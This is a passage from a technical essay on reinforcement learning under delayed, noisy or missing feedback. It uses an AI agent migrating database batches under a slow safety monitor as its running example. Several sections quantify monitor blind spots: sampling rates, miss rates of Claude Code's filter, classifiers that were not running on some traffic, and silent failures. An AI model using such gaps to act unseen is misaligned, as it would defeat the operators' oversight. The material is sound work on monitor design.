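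The agent can easily store one state and 64 actions, and an LLM agent's conversation record usually contains its actions anyway. But the growth makes the best policy harder to calculate or train, because each value of the augmented state may call for a different choice. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, still treats state augmentation as the foundation for learning under constant or bounded delays, but notes that learning needs more data as the history gets longer.

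A cheap alternative is to predict the present state and act as if the prediction were true. Liotet describes a version by Walsh and colleagues that feeds the single most likely present state to a policy made for a world without delay. If the most likely next state always has a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$, this loses at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in total value, where $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward or penalty in one step. For the migration, with $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is $198\,R_{\max}$. No two policies can differ by more than $200\,R_{\max}$ in any case, so this guarantees almost nothing.

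Acting on the most likely state also works poorly when harm is rare. After 34 unverified migrations, the system is still slightly more likely to be healthy than broken ($0.98^{34} \approx 0.503$), so an agent following this rule would continue as if nothing could be wrong.

Other methods predict a distribution over possible present states, usually one step at a time, so small errors build up over a long delay. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) instead trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, to predict the unseen states directly.

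Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, shrink the augmented state space by merging states that imply the same belief about the present. If actions have no random effects, merging loses nothing, and the merged problem has no more states than the original problem without delay. If actions do have random effects, they can only bound the loss, and the bound depends on how much the merged states differ in their rewards and in what follows them.

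They tested a simplified version on six simulated robots with delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps. The version uses an agent trained as if there were no delay as a guide for the delayed agent, which is exact only when nothing is random. These are the scores for a running robot called HalfCheetah, where the same learning algorithm without any delay scored 8,608:

| Method | Delay 5 | Delay 10 | Delay 20 |
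|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the delay | −276 | −281 | −262 |
| Predict the present state step by step | 1,753 | 555 | 553 |
| Full augmented state | 2,131 | 946 | 111 |
| Augmented state with cheaper value estimates | 5,216 | 4,267 | 2,861 |
| The same, plus merging | 5,226 | 4,551 | 4,089 |

The full augmented state contains everything the best policy needs, but at a delay of 20 the agent learned almost nothing from it in a million steps. Merging made little difference at a delay of 5 but a large difference at 20, where it scored best on all six robots. At the shorter delays, another method beat it on two of the robots. The scores are averages over all of training, so they reflect learning speed as well as final performance.

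Randomness weakens the method, as the theory predicts. When Lee and colleagues added noise to the movements of five robots, with a standard deviation of 10% of the largest possible action, the method kept 65% to 84% of its noise-free score with merging and 69% to 89% without it.

### Why a belief about the present is not enough

Merging by belief fails in the migration even though the beliefs are exactly equal. Suppose agents A and B each have one batch left to migrate. Both last saw a healthy system and have migrated one batch since, so both give the system a 0.98 chance of being healthy. A's verdict on that batch is due at the next step. B's monitor checks only a sample of batches and skipped this one, so B will not get a verdict.

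For either agent, migrating the last batch now is worth

$$0.98^2 - 20 \times (1 - 0.98^2) \approx 0.17.$$

If A waits one step, which reduces its payoff by 0.02, it will know whether the system is healthy and can choose to migrate only if it is. Each such migration is worth $0.98 - 20 \times 0.02 = 0.58$, so waiting is worth $0.98 \times 0.58 - 0.02 \approx 0.55$ to A. If B waits, it learns nothing and ends up with 0.15. A should therefore wait and B should migrate at once, even though they have the same beliefs about the present.

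The problem also arises when every verdict arrives. Suppose each verdict comes five steps late and each step of waiting carries a penalty of 0.1. Agent A migrated its batch five steps ago and has been reading records since, while agent B read records for four steps and then migrated. A will learn from its next verdict whether its migration did any damage, but B's next four verdicts can only confirm that reading is harmless. Waiting is worth 0.47 to A and 0.07 to B, and migrating now is worth 0.17 to either, so A should wait and B should migrate.

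This is consistent with the rule that a belief is a sufficient statistic in a POMDP, because the rule requires a belief about the POMDP's full state. As Karamzade and colleagues explain, a delayed MDP becomes a POMDP if its state consists of the last $d+1$ states, of which the agent sees only the oldest. A sufficient belief therefore has to cover all $d+1$ states, including the past ones that later verdicts will reveal. A and B agree about the last of these states but not about the earlier ones.

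*Directly Forecasting Belief* treats the belief about the present as enough to turn the delayed problem back into an ordinary MDP, but *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* says that under delay this belief doesn't evolve in a Markovian way, meaning that the present belief and action don't determine the probabilities of the next belief. The five-step example supports the second view because A and B hold the same belief, but if both wait, A's next verdict will change its belief and B's won't. Liotet gives another counterexample, in which the agent considers two states equally likely and a policy based on that belief does worse than one based on the augmented state.

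Control theorists had faced a similar problem decades earlier. Liotet recounts that Witsenhausen conjectured in 1971 that several controllers sharing their information after a delay could replace the shared history with a belief about the current state. Varaiya and Walrand showed in 1978 that this is false for delays longer than one step.

A delay of one step is a special case because the next verdict is then about the present state. In the migration example, only migrations can damage the system, so the agent need not distinguish the other three actions. Once it has seen that the system is broken, nothing it did afterwards matters. It can therefore safely merge histories until it tracks only whether it migrated at each of the last $d$ steps, plus one value for a broken system. Further merging histories that produce the same belief leaves only the number of migrations to track.

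| Delay | Full augmented state | Safe merging, $2^d + 1$ | Merging by present belief, $d + 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2,048 | 33 | 7 |
| 10 | 2,097,152 | 1,025 | 12 |

The two kinds of merging are equivalent when the delay is one step. At longer delays, merging by belief discards the time of each migration, and so also when the agent will find out about it.

Some planning shortcuts have the same flaw. Liotet describes one that takes action values calculated for an agent without delay, averages them over the belief, and picks the action with the highest average. It picks the same action for A and B. This can suit a robot that has to keep moving, but for an agent deciding whether to wait for a safety verdict, it leaves out the main benefit of waiting.

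### When the verdicts are unreliable

A verdict with errors no longer reveals the old state, so the agent needs a belief in its place. Bander and White proved that the belief about the state $d$ steps ago, together with all the actions since, is a sufficient statistic. Write $\beta_{t-d}$ for that belief, with the latest verdict included. When the next verdict $o_{t-d+1}$ arrives, the agent moves the belief forward by one step and adjusts it by how well each state explains the verdict:

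$$\beta_{t-d+1}(x') \;\propto\; O(o_{t-d+1} \mid x', a_{t-d}) \sum_x P(x' \mid x, a_{t-d})\, \beta_{t-d}(x).$$

The symbol $\propto$ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. It then drops $a_{t-d}$ from the list.

Suppose that, before the verdict, the agent gave the system a 98% chance of having been healthy five steps ago. The monitor catches 83% of broken states and wrongly flags 0.4% of healthy ones. A good verdict raises the 98% to 99.65%, and a flag lowers it to 19%. If the verdict is good and the agent has migrated five batches since, the chance that the system is healthy now is 90.1%, compared with 90.4% if the monitor were perfect. The monitor's errors therefore change the forecast by 0.3 percentage points. If two of the five steps had been only reads and the agent forgot this, its forecast would be off by 3.7 points. A complete action log thus improves the forecast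 more than a more accurate monitor would when the verdict is good. The monitor's accuracy matters much more after a flag, because a 19% chance of a false alarm may decide whether the agent halts the migration.

Calculating this belief requires a model of the system, which an operator may not have. Karamzade and colleagues train a world model, a neural network that learns a compact internal state and predicts how it changes. Delayed observations can still be used for training because they all arrive eventually, and the training program can match each one to the step it describes. The agent then acts on either the last internal state and the actions taken since, or a prediction of the current internal state. One of these methods outperformed a naive use of the same model by up to 250%.

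### A fast check and a slow audit

Most operators have more than one signal. Altman and Koole (1995), in *Control of a random walk with noisy delayed information*, studied a controller that immediately gets a noisy hint about the latest change in a queue's length and learns the exact length one step later. They showed that the last exact length, the last action and the hint together form the state of an ordinary MDP. The best policy again has a threshold, which depends on the hint. For a given hint, the last action shifts the threshold by at most one customer.

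The same reasoning applies to a longer audit delay. Suppose an audit reveals the exact state $D$ steps late, while a fast check immediately gives a noisy verdict on each step. The agent needs the last audited state, its actions since then, and every fast verdict on the steps the audit hasn't reached. It can discard a fast verdict only once the audit has covered that step.

An agent that keeps only the latest fast verdict discards useful information from the earlier ones. Suppose the audit found a healthy system five steps ago and the agent has migrated five batches since. The fast check has the same error rates as the monitor, and all five batches passed it.

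| What the agent remembers | Chance that the system is broken |
|---|---|
| Audit and actions only | 9.6% |
| Also the latest fast verdict | 1.8% |
| Also all five fast verdicts | 0.4% |

The last figure assumes that the check's errors are independent. If the check always misses a particular kind of damage, four more passes barely change the chance, which stays at about 1.8%. An operator who doesn't know how the errors are related should use the higher figure.

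Different signals can also report on different parts of a system. In the migration, a quick test might cover the conversion script while an audit covers the customer database. Adlakha, Lall and Goldsmith (2008), in *Information State for Markov Decision Processes with Network Delays*, worked out how much history a central controller needs in such cases. Part $i$ of the system has its own state $x^i$, which the controller sees $N_i$ steps late. Part $i$ can also affect part $j$, and $M_{ij}$ is the extra delay before it does, so $M_{ij} = 0$ means that the effect shows at the next step. The controller must keep the last $k_i$ actions on part $i$, where

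$$k_i = \max\Big\{N_i,\; \max_{j \to i}\,(N_j - M_{ji} - 1)\Big\},$$

and the inner maximum runs over the parts that affect part $i$. It must also keep the latest observed state of part $i$ and the $w_i$ states before that, where

$$w_i = \max\Big\{k_i,\; \max_{i \to j}\,(k_j + M_{ij})\Big\} - N_i,$$

and the inner maximum runs over the parts that part $i$ affects. With only one part, $k = N$ and $w = 0$, which gives back the last observed state and the $d$ actions since.

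Suppose the controller sees the script's state 2 steps late and the database's state 20 steps late. The script affects the database at the next step, and the database doesn't affect the script. Then:

| | Script | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Delay $N_i$ | 2 | 20 |
| Actions to keep, $k_i$ | 2 | 20 |
| Earlier states to keep, $w_i$ | 18 | 0 |
| Total states to keep | 19 | 1 |

The controller has to keep 19 readings of the script even though only the latest gives new information about the script itself. The older ones show which batches went through a faulty script, and so what probably happened to the database during the 20 steps that no audit has covered. Once the audit covers a step, the controller no longer needs the script reading from before that step. If the script couldn't affect the database, one reading of the script and one of the database would be enough.

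This window doesn't grow, however long the migration runs. Adlakha, Lall and Goldsmith (2011), in *Networked Markov Decision Processes With Delays*, obtained a similar bound when actions also take effect late. Their bound depends only on the delays and on which parts of the system affect which others.

The 2008 theorem assumes that each part has finitely many states and that the controller observes those states without error. It also assumes that random disturbances affect the parts independently and that one controller receives every signal and remembers every action. A company whose security and database teams keep separate logs doesn't meet the last condition until someone combines the logs. If a check sometimes misses faults, the controller doesn't observe the states without error, so it needs a belief about the state at the start of the window instead of the exact state.

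The delays must also be fixed and known. Random delays can make observations arrive out of order, and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) shows that in a partially observed system, adding a list of past actions to the state is then no longer enough.

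## Updating when verdicts come at random times, out of order or not at all

When every verdict takes exactly $d$ steps, the agent can always predict which batch the next verdict will concern. With random delays, it may receive no verdicts at one step and three at the next, and one of the three may concern an older batch than one whose verdict has already arrived.

If verdicts are exact, the agent can ignore all those it has received except the one about the latest step. The state reported in that verdict and the actions taken since that step make up the augmented state, which determines the odds of everything that follows, so a late report on an earlier step adds nothing. In the model from *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, where observations arrive in order, the only other thing the agent needs to track is how many steps have passed since a new observation arrived,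 because this affects when the next one is likely to come.

When verdicts are noisy, however, an agent that keeps only the verdict on the latest batch can lose important evidence, such as a late flag on an earlier batch. Suppose an audit found the system healthy, and the agent has migrated five batches since, each with a 0.02 chance of permanently breaking the system. The monitor, with its usual 83% catch rate and 0.4% rate of false flags, has so far returned good verdicts on batches 1 and 4, which leave a 3.1% chance that the system is now broken. Then a flag on batch 2 arrives, and the chance rises to 48%. Either the flag or the good verdict on batch 4 must be wrong, because a system that was broken after batch 2 would still be broken after batch 4. The two errors are about equally likely here because misses are much more common than false alarms, but broken systems are much rarer than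 healthy ones.

### Replaying the record from the last complete step

Karamzade and colleagues, whose earlier work covered fixed delays, turn this problem into an ordinary POMDP in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*. The observation $o_\tau$ from step $\tau$ arrives at step $\tau + d_\tau$, where $d_\tau$ is random. The state of the new POMDP consists of the real state and a buffer of observations that the world has produced but not yet delivered:

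$$u_t = \{(o_\tau, \tau, d_\tau) : \tau \le t \le \tau + d_\tau\}.$$

At each step the buffer releases the observations due, each labelled with the step it describes. The agent can't see inside the buffer, so in principle its belief has to cover the buffer's contents as well as the real state. The number of possibilities grows exponentially with the longest delay.

In practice the agent can go back to the last point at which its record has no gaps. Let $\kappa_t$ be the latest step such that every observation up to and including that step has arrived. The agent stores its belief about step $\kappa_t$, together with every later action and observation. Whenever something new arrives, it starts from the stored belief and works forward to the present one step at a time:

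$$b_\tau(x') \;\propto\; w_\tau(x') \sum_x P(x' \mid x, a_{\tau-1})\, b_{\tau-1}(x).$$

The weight $w_\tau(x')$ is $O(o_\tau \mid x', a_{\tau-1})$ if the observation from step $\tau$ has arrived, and 1 if it hasn't. The result is the same whatever order the observations came in.

In the example, $\kappa$ was 1 before the flag on batch 2 arrived and 2 afterwards. A verdict on batch 3 would move $\kappa$ straight to 4, because the agent already has the verdict on batch 4. But if the verdict on batch 3 never comes, $\kappa$ stays at 2 and the replay gets longer with every step. Karamzade and colleagues assume that every observation arrives eventually. They suggest capping the buffer at a maximum delay, which saves memory but makes the belief less accurate.

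The replay also has to match each verdict to the step it describes, which is another reason to put an identifier on every action. A weight of 1 for a missing verdict is correct only if the delay doesn't depend on what the verdict will be, but with many safety monitors it does.

### How well replay works

Karamzade and colleagues added the replay to Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains the agent inside that model. As in their earlier work, they train the model on the complete record once every observation has arrived. They train the agent on the information available to it at each step, so the log has to record which observations had arrived by then.

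The first tests used six simulated robots, with delays spread evenly over 0 to 10 steps or 0 to 20 steps. The table compares average scores with those of the best of three other methods.

| Robot | Replay, delays 0–10 | Best rival | Replay, delays 0–20 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,985 | 4,180 | 2,959 | 4,240 |
| Hopper | 2,251 | 2,694 | 1,714 | 2,982 |
| Humanoid | 1,854 | 1,063 | 856 | 545 |
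| HumanoidStandup | 220,017 | 145,293 | 195,611 | 139,807 |
| Reacher | −6.37 | −6.36 | −7.06 | −6.59 |
| Swimmer | 347.0 | 346.6 | 349.6 | 348.3 |

Replay clearly beat the other methods on the two humanoid robots, but it clearly lost on HalfCheetah and Hopper at the longer delays. On Hopper, the winner was a much cruder version of Dreamer that takes the recent observations as one block, with zeros for those that haven't arrived. Replay offers little benefit on these robots because their sensors report the full state, so the latest observation is enough. It compared somewhat better when movements were random. When the researchers added noise to HalfCheetah's movements, with delays of up to 10 steps, a rival matched or slightly beat replay at the three lower noise levels, but replay won at the two highest, by 1,070 to 865 and by 554 to 338.

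A second set of tests used a robot arm that receives only camera images, so no single observation is enough. Each episode lasted 50 steps. The alternatives were an agent that treats the latest image as current and an agent that stays still until a new image arrives.

| Task | Latest image, delays 0–5 | Replay, delays 0–5 | Latest image, delays about 20 | Replay, delays about 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
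| Press a button behind a wall | 99% | 84% | 10% | 87% |
| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slide a plate | 65% | 97% | 0% | 70% |
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% | 25% | 100% |

At short delays, treating old images as current was good enough on three tasks and better than replay on one. At long delays, it failed on every task except the drawer. The waiting agent never succeeded at the button or plate tasks, even with delays of at most 5 steps, because it ran out of time. Karamzade and colleagues found no published method designed for this setting, so they compared only against these two simple strategies.

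Operators rarely know in advance how slow a monitor will be, so agents need to handle delays that differ from those in training. After training on delays of 0 to 20 steps, the replay agent scored much higher with delays of 0 to 10 and about the same with delays of 10 to 20. The cruder version of Dreamer barely improved with shorter delays and got worse with longer ones. In a harsher test, the researchers trained an agent without any delay and added replay only afterwards. With delays of 0 to 10 steps, this agent scored 1,809 on Humanoid, against 1,854 for the agent trained with delays, but only 2,642 on HalfCheetah, against 4,985. It did better on HumanoidStandup, probably because neither agent had finished learning that task.

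### When the agent can't tell how late its own action will be

An agent may also not know how long a delay will be when it chooses an action. If the migration agent sends a command over a network, it doesn't know when the command will arrive or which of its earlier commands will take effect first.

In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (Wikman, Proutiere and Broman, 2026), the agent sends a matrix of actions instead of a single action. Row $i$ contains the actions to take if the matrix arrives $i$ steps after the observation it is based on. The first entry in the row is for the step when the matrix arrives, and the rest are for the steps that follow, in case no newer matrix arrives. For example, if a matrix based on step 17 arrives at step 20, the receiving system uses the third row. It takes the first action at step 20 and, if no newer matrix arrives, the second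 at step 21 and the third at step 22. It discards a matrix that arrives after a newer one or with a longer delay than the rows cover.

To fill in a row, the agent must guess which earlier actions will take effect in the meantime. It assumes every matrix still on its way has the same delay as the one it is now preparing for. This assumption is exactly right for constant delays, nearly right for delays that change slowly, and wrong when the delay suddenly jumps.

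Wikman and colleagues recorded 100,000 delays on each of two university WiFi connections and replayed them in simulations of five robots. These are the best average scores with the delays from the university library:

| Robot | Matrix of actions | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,381 | 2,423 |
| Humanoid | 5,606 | 2,867 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,369 | 4,159 |
| Hopper | 3,203 | 2,825 |
| Walker2d | 4,425 | 2,696 |

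Most of the strongest competing methods assumed every delay was as long as the worst case, which put them at a disadvantage. When Wikman and colleagues also tested versions that assumed shorter delays, the matrix method was still the best in 15 of 25 combinations of robot and delay pattern. It lost once even to the worst-case versions, by 2,898 to 3,074, on Ant with delays from a simulated queue.

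Discarding late commands makes sense because newer commands rest on newer information, but discarding late verdicts would be a mistake, as the flag on batch 2 showed. The matrix could still suit a request for human approval, which may sit unread for an unknown number of steps. The migration agent could ask to migrate a batch immediately if approval comes within five steps, or after comparing the records again if it comes within fifty. After fifty steps, it would drop the request.

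### Learning from late and missing observations

So far the agent has had a model of its system or plenty of simulated practice. An agent that learns on the job makes mistakes along the way, and researchers measure these by regret, the total reward it loses compared with the best policy that receives the same late information. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* bounds the regret over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. Let $D$ be the longest delay plus one. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with $K$, the regret is at most proportional to

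$$\min(H, D)^{5/2}\sqrt{H^3\,|S|\,|A|\,K}.$$

Regret grows with the square root of $K$, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The bound contains $|S| \times |A|$, although the augmented state can take about $|S| \times |A|^D$ values, because the agent only has to learn how the original system moves in one step and how long observations take. It can calculate the rest. No algorithm can improve much on this dependence, since for a constant delay of $D$ steps some systems force a regret of at least $H\sqrt{D|S||A|K}/(72\sqrt{2})$. Calculating the best policy can still take exponentially long, even if the agent needs little data.

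Missing observations are harder to learn from than late ones because they never arrive. To learn how one state leads to the next, the agent needs to see two consecutive states. If it sees each state with probability $\lambda$, it sees both with probability $\lambda^2$, and when $\lambda$ is small the regret bound grows in proportion to $1/\lambda^2$. For a monitor that samples 25% of steps, the bound is about 16 times larger. At the 0.2% rate that Anthropic used for some internal traffic, the factor is 250,000. These are upper limits, so an agent may do better, but one that sees two consecutive states only four times in a million can't learn much from them. The paper also proves a bound that depends less on the number of states, but only if $\lambda$ is greater than $1 - 1/|A|$, or 75% for an agent with four actions.

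An agent with low regret can still lose reward because of the delay, since regret is measured against a policy with the same delay. In the paper's example, the agent has one chance to earn a reward, at step $d+1$, and the right action depends on its starting state. If the delay is $d$ steps, the agent learns that state just in time and loses nothing, but if the delay is $d+1$ steps, it has to guess between two actions and loses half the reward on average.

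These results assume that observations arrive in order and that the agent is told when one is lost. A monitor that reports only harmful actions breaks the second assumption. When it sends nothing, the agent can't tell whether the action was fine, a report is still on its way, or nobody checked it.

### What silence says about an action

Suppose the agent migrated a batch $k$ steps ago and has heard nothing. As in the original example, each batch is harmful with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the monitor catches a share $s$ of harmful batches. Let $F(k)$ be the chance that a flag, if one is coming, has come by step $k$. A harmful batch produces no flag by then if the monitor misses it or if the flag is still on its way:

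$$\Pr(\text{no flag} \mid \text{harmful}) = (1-s) + s\,(1 - F(k)) = 1 - sF(k).$$

Ignoring false flags, a good batch never produces one. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(\text{harmful} \mid \text{no flag after } k \text{ steps}) = \frac{p\,(1 - sF(k))}{p\,(1 - sF(k)) + (1-p)} = \frac{p\,(1 - sF(k))}{1 - psF(k)}.$$

In this example, $p = 0.02$, $s = 0.83$, and a pending flag has a 10% chance of arriving at each step, so $F(k) = 1 - 0.9^k$. If one action in ten never gets a review, $F(k)$ is 10% smaller for every $k$.

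| Silent steps | Risk if the monitor reviews everything | Risk if it never reviews one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 5 | 1.33% | 1.40% |
| 10 | 0.93% | 1.04% |
| 20 | 0.55% | 0.70% |
| 50 | 0.35% | 0.52% |
| No limit | 0.35% | 0.51% |

The risk never reaches zero, however long the agent waits, because the monitor misses some harmful batches. Low coverage has the same effect as a low catch rate, since only the product $sF(k)$ matters. The risk levels off at 1.59% with a monitor that samples 25% of actions, but falls only from 2% to 1.997% with one that samples 0.2%. Including the false flags would change these figures by less than 0.01 percentage points.

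Advertisers have the same problem with purchases, because a customer who will never buy looks just like one who hasn't bought yet. A purchase can come up to a month after the advertisement, according to Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014). Chapelle's model of the delay treats a missing purchase as a "no" if enough time has passed and leaves the customer out of the training data if it is too early to tell. In Chapelle's data, only 35% of purchases came within an hour and about 13% took more than two weeks, according to *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017). In their model, an advertisement leads to a purchase with probability $\theta$, and the purchase shows up within $k$ steps with probability $\tau_k$. The chance of seeing no purchase by then is $1 - \theta\tau_k$, which is the denominator of the silence formula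 with $\theta = ps$.

Silence about many actions can be strong evidence against a shared fault. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a bug in the conversion script has made each of the last ten batches harmful. The batches are now 1 to 10 steps old, and the monitor has flagged none of them. If the bug existed, the chance of ten silences would be the product of the terms $1 - sF(k)$ for $k = 1$ to 10, which is 1.2%. The chance of a bug therefore falls from 2% to 0.024%, whereas the oldest batch's silence alone would lower it only to 0.93%.

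An agent that uses replay can account for a missing verdict by changing the weight for that step. If the verdict would by now be $k$ steps old, the weight is $1 - sF(k)$ for a broken state and stays at 1 for a healthy one.

### Telling a slow monitor from a stopped one

All of this assumes that the monitor is running. If it has stopped, no action receives a verdict, and the agent grows more confident for no reason. The agent can't tell from the lack of verdicts alone that the monitor has stopped. Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), trace several impossibility results in distributed computing to the same difficulty of determining whether a process has crashed or is only "very slow".

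Suppose there is a 5% chance that the monitor was down for the whole period. This matters little for a single batch, where the risk after a long silence levels off at 0.43% instead of 0.35%. It matters more for the shared bug, because the chance of a bug after ten silent batches is 0.12% instead of 0.024%, and further silence cannot bring it below 0.10%.

A long silence is evidence that the monitor has stopped, but that evidence builds slowly if flags are rare. In the running example, a working monitor flags about 2.1% of batches, including false flags. After 100 batches with overdue verdicts and no flag, the chance that the monitor is down has risen from 5% to only 29%.

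Heartbeats are a much faster check. A program sends these short messages at regular intervals to show that it is still running, and if none arrives within a set time, the receiver suspects that the program has stopped. *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) describes the trade-off in choosing this timeout. A short timeout lets the receiver detect crashes quickly but often makes it suspect programs that are merely slow, while a longer one reduces these mistakes but delays detection. Chandra and Toueg outline a way to adjust the timeout. When a heartbeat arrives from a suspected program, the receiver withdraws the suspicion and lengthens the timeout for that program.

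Chandra and Toueg judge such detectors by completeness (eventually suspecting every crashed program) and accuracy (limiting how often they suspect working ones). No detector can guarantee both if message delays have no limit. Chandra and Toueg therefore design their algorithms so that a bad detector can stop progress but can't cause a wrong decision. The migration agent could likewise pause risky work whenever it suspects the monitor has crashed, so that a false suspicion only delays that work.

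The agent doesn't need to choose a single timeout either. Hayashibara and colleagues calculate a suspicion level that rises continuously while no heartbeat arrives. Apache Pekko's *Phi Accrual Failure Detector*, the documentation of a software toolkit that uses the method, gives the formula as

$$\phi = -\log_{10}\bigl(1 - F_h(\text{time since last heartbeat})\bigr),$$

where $F_h$ is a normal distribution fitted to the gaps between past heartbeats. If the gaps average 1 second with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds, $\phi$ reaches 1 after 1.26 seconds and 3 after 1.62 seconds.

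A $\phi$ of 3 means a working program would leave a gap this long once in a thousand times. It doesn't mean there is a 99.9% chance that the program has stopped. If the chance of a stoppage was 0.1% to begin with, a stoppage and an ordinary delay are now about equally likely.

Different levels of suspicion can trigger different responses. In an example from Hayashibara and colleagues, a program that hands out jobs stops sending new ones to a silent worker at a low level, reassigns its unfinished jobs at a moderate level, and drops the worker at a high level. An agent could likewise postpone its riskiest actions at a low level and alert a person at a high one. In a week-long test between Japan and Switzerland, with nearly six million heartbeats, the detection method did about as well as two other adaptive detectors.

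### Explicit all-clear messages

A heartbeat shows that the monitor is running, but the monitor may still have skipped a particular action. When Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers were not running on contractors' traffic, the classifier service would probably have kept sending heartbeats, because it was still checking other traffic.

An explicit all-clear for each action closes this gap and also lets the agent distinguish reviewed batches from those still waiting. After ten silent steps, the 0.93% risk is an average over both groups. The monitor has already reviewed about 65% of unflagged batches and found nothing, and their risk is 0.35%. The other 35% are still waiting for review and have the original 2% risk. With all-clears, the agent can build on the reviewed batches and be careful with the rest.

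The meaning of silence then changes. If good and bad verdicts take equally long, a missing verdict says nothing about the action, and the risk stays at 2% until one comes. If bad verdicts take longer, silence is a warning. Suppose the monitor works in two stages with the error rates of Claude Code's fast filter, which flags 8.5% of ordinary actions and misses 6.6% of overeager ones. It sends an all-clear after one step if the filter finds nothing, and passes everything else to a slow second review. If no all-clear has come after one step, the chance that the action was harmful is

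$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.934}{0.02 \times 0.934 + 0.98 \times 0.085} \approx 18\%.$$

The same missing message can therefore lower the estimated risk, leave it unchanged or raise it ninefold, depending on how the monitor reports. The operator has to tell the agent which case applies and update the rule if the monitor changes.

Even an all-clear doesn't prove that the monitor still catches what it should. An operator can check by planting known harmful actions in a test copy and counting how many the monitor flags, much as Apollo Research did with artificial attacks on Claude Code's classifier.

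### Estimating how long flags take

The silence formula requires $F$, the distribution of flag delays. If the monitor sends a verdict on every action, the operator can estimate $F$ with the Kaplan–Meier estimator. If it sends only flags, the operator doesn't know for which silent actions a flag will arrive later. The log contains only the flags that have already arrived, and for recent actions these are the ones with short delays.

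This bias can be large. Suppose the agent has taken one action per step for 20 steps, and each flag has a 10% chance per step of arriving. The true mean delay is 10 steps, but the flags received so far have a mean delay of about 5.3 steps. An operator who fits the same kind of distribution to that mean will calculate a risk of 0.55% instead of 0.93% after ten steps without a flag.

Epidemiologists call this right truncation and routinely correct for it, because recent infections take time to appear in official counts. According to *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, the simplest remedy is to drop the estimates for the last few days or mark them as unreliable. A monitor that did this would also hide a recent slowdown.

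A better correction compares each flag's delay only with delays short enough for the flag to have arrived by now. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* divides the probability of each observed delay by the probability that the report would have arrived by now. For a flag with delay $d$ on an action taken $n$ steps ago, this gives $f(d)/F(n)$, where $f(d)$ is the chance of a delay of exactly $d$ and $F(n)$ is the chance of a delay of at most $n$. The operator then picks the delay distribution that maximizes the product of these terms.

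The operator can also estimate $F$ without assuming any particular shape, by working backwards from the longest delay. Let $q_j$ be the number of flags with a delay of at most $j$ on actions at least $j$ steps old, and let $r_j$ be the number of these with a delay of exactly $j$. If $M$ is the longest delay that the log can show, then

$$\frac{F(d)}{F(M)} \approx \prod_{j=d+1}^{M}\left(1 - \frac{r_j}{q_j}\right).$$

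Suppose a monitor's flags take 1, 2 or 3 steps, and the log contains 80 of them:

| Age of the action | Delay 1 | Delay 2 | Delay 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps or more | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 10 | 10 | too early |
| 1 step | 10 | too early | too early |

When all the flags are counted together, half appear to arrive within one step. The corrected estimate is 40%, since $F(2)/F(3) = 1 - 10/50 = 0.8$ and $F(1)/F(3) = 0.8 \times (1 - 30/60) = 0.4$.

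Assuming a shape for the distribution of delays can make the estimate steadier when flags are few, but the shape may be wrong. Chapelle's model assumes an exponential distribution, in which a purchase that hasn't come yet is equally likely to come at any moment. Delays in human review clearly don't fit this assumption if reviewers go home at night. *Display advertising* (2017) points out that nobody knows how well the estimator performs for other shapes. The model in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) drops the assumption, and it predicted purchases better on a real data set.

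Delays also change over time. *Timely epidemic monitoring in the presence of reporting delays* estimated that New York City reported 4.1% of COVID-19 cases on the day of the test and 87% within five days in August and September 2020, but also found that the distribution shifted. *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay*, on HIV surveillance in Europe, explains that no method can estimate a delay distribution that changes in arbitrary ways. The operator therefore has to make an assumption, such as that this week's delays resemble last week's, and should discard old data when the monitor or staff changes.

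Once the operator has $F$, recent actions can contribute to the estimated rate of harm as well. Counting only actions with a verdict doesn't work for a monitor that sends only flags because, as Vernade and colleagues note about purchases, the rate would always come out at 100%. They instead count each action in proportion to the chance that its result would have arrived by now:

$$\widehat{ps} = \frac{\text{flags received}}{\sum_i F(n_i)},$$

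where $n_i$ is the age of action $i$. With a 10% chance of arrival per step, the last 20 actions count as about 12. In simulations with a mean delay of 500 steps, this learned much faster at first than ignoring the latest 1,000 actions, although the advantage disappeared in the long run. Vernade and colleagues assume that the operator already knows $F$ and that it is the same for every kind of action.

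None of these methods can find the share of actions the monitor never reviews. The backward estimate gives $F(d)$ only as a fraction of $F(M)$, so it looks the same whether the monitor reviews every action or one in ten. *Nowcasting officially reported highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreak counts* shows this in a simulation where a quarter of outbreaks never enter the database, and no analysis of the database can recover them. To know whether the risk levels off at 0.35% or 0.51%, the operator needs the monitor's record of what it reviewed, or an audit of actions it never flagged.

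## Choosing between acting now and waiting for the verdict

The agent has now estimated how risky an action is and when the verdict will come. To choose between acting and waiting, it has to compare the harm the verdict could prevent with the drawbacks of waiting.

Suppose the migration agent has converted a batch and sent it to the monitor, but hasn't yet written it to the live database. Nobody can reverse the write. (If somebody could, acting early would be less risky, because a late flag could still lead to a repair.) As in the original example, each batch is harmful with probability 0.02, independently of the others.

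### When the delay is known

If the agent writes the batch immediately, the expected value is

$$V_{\text{act}} = (1-p)\,G - pL.$$

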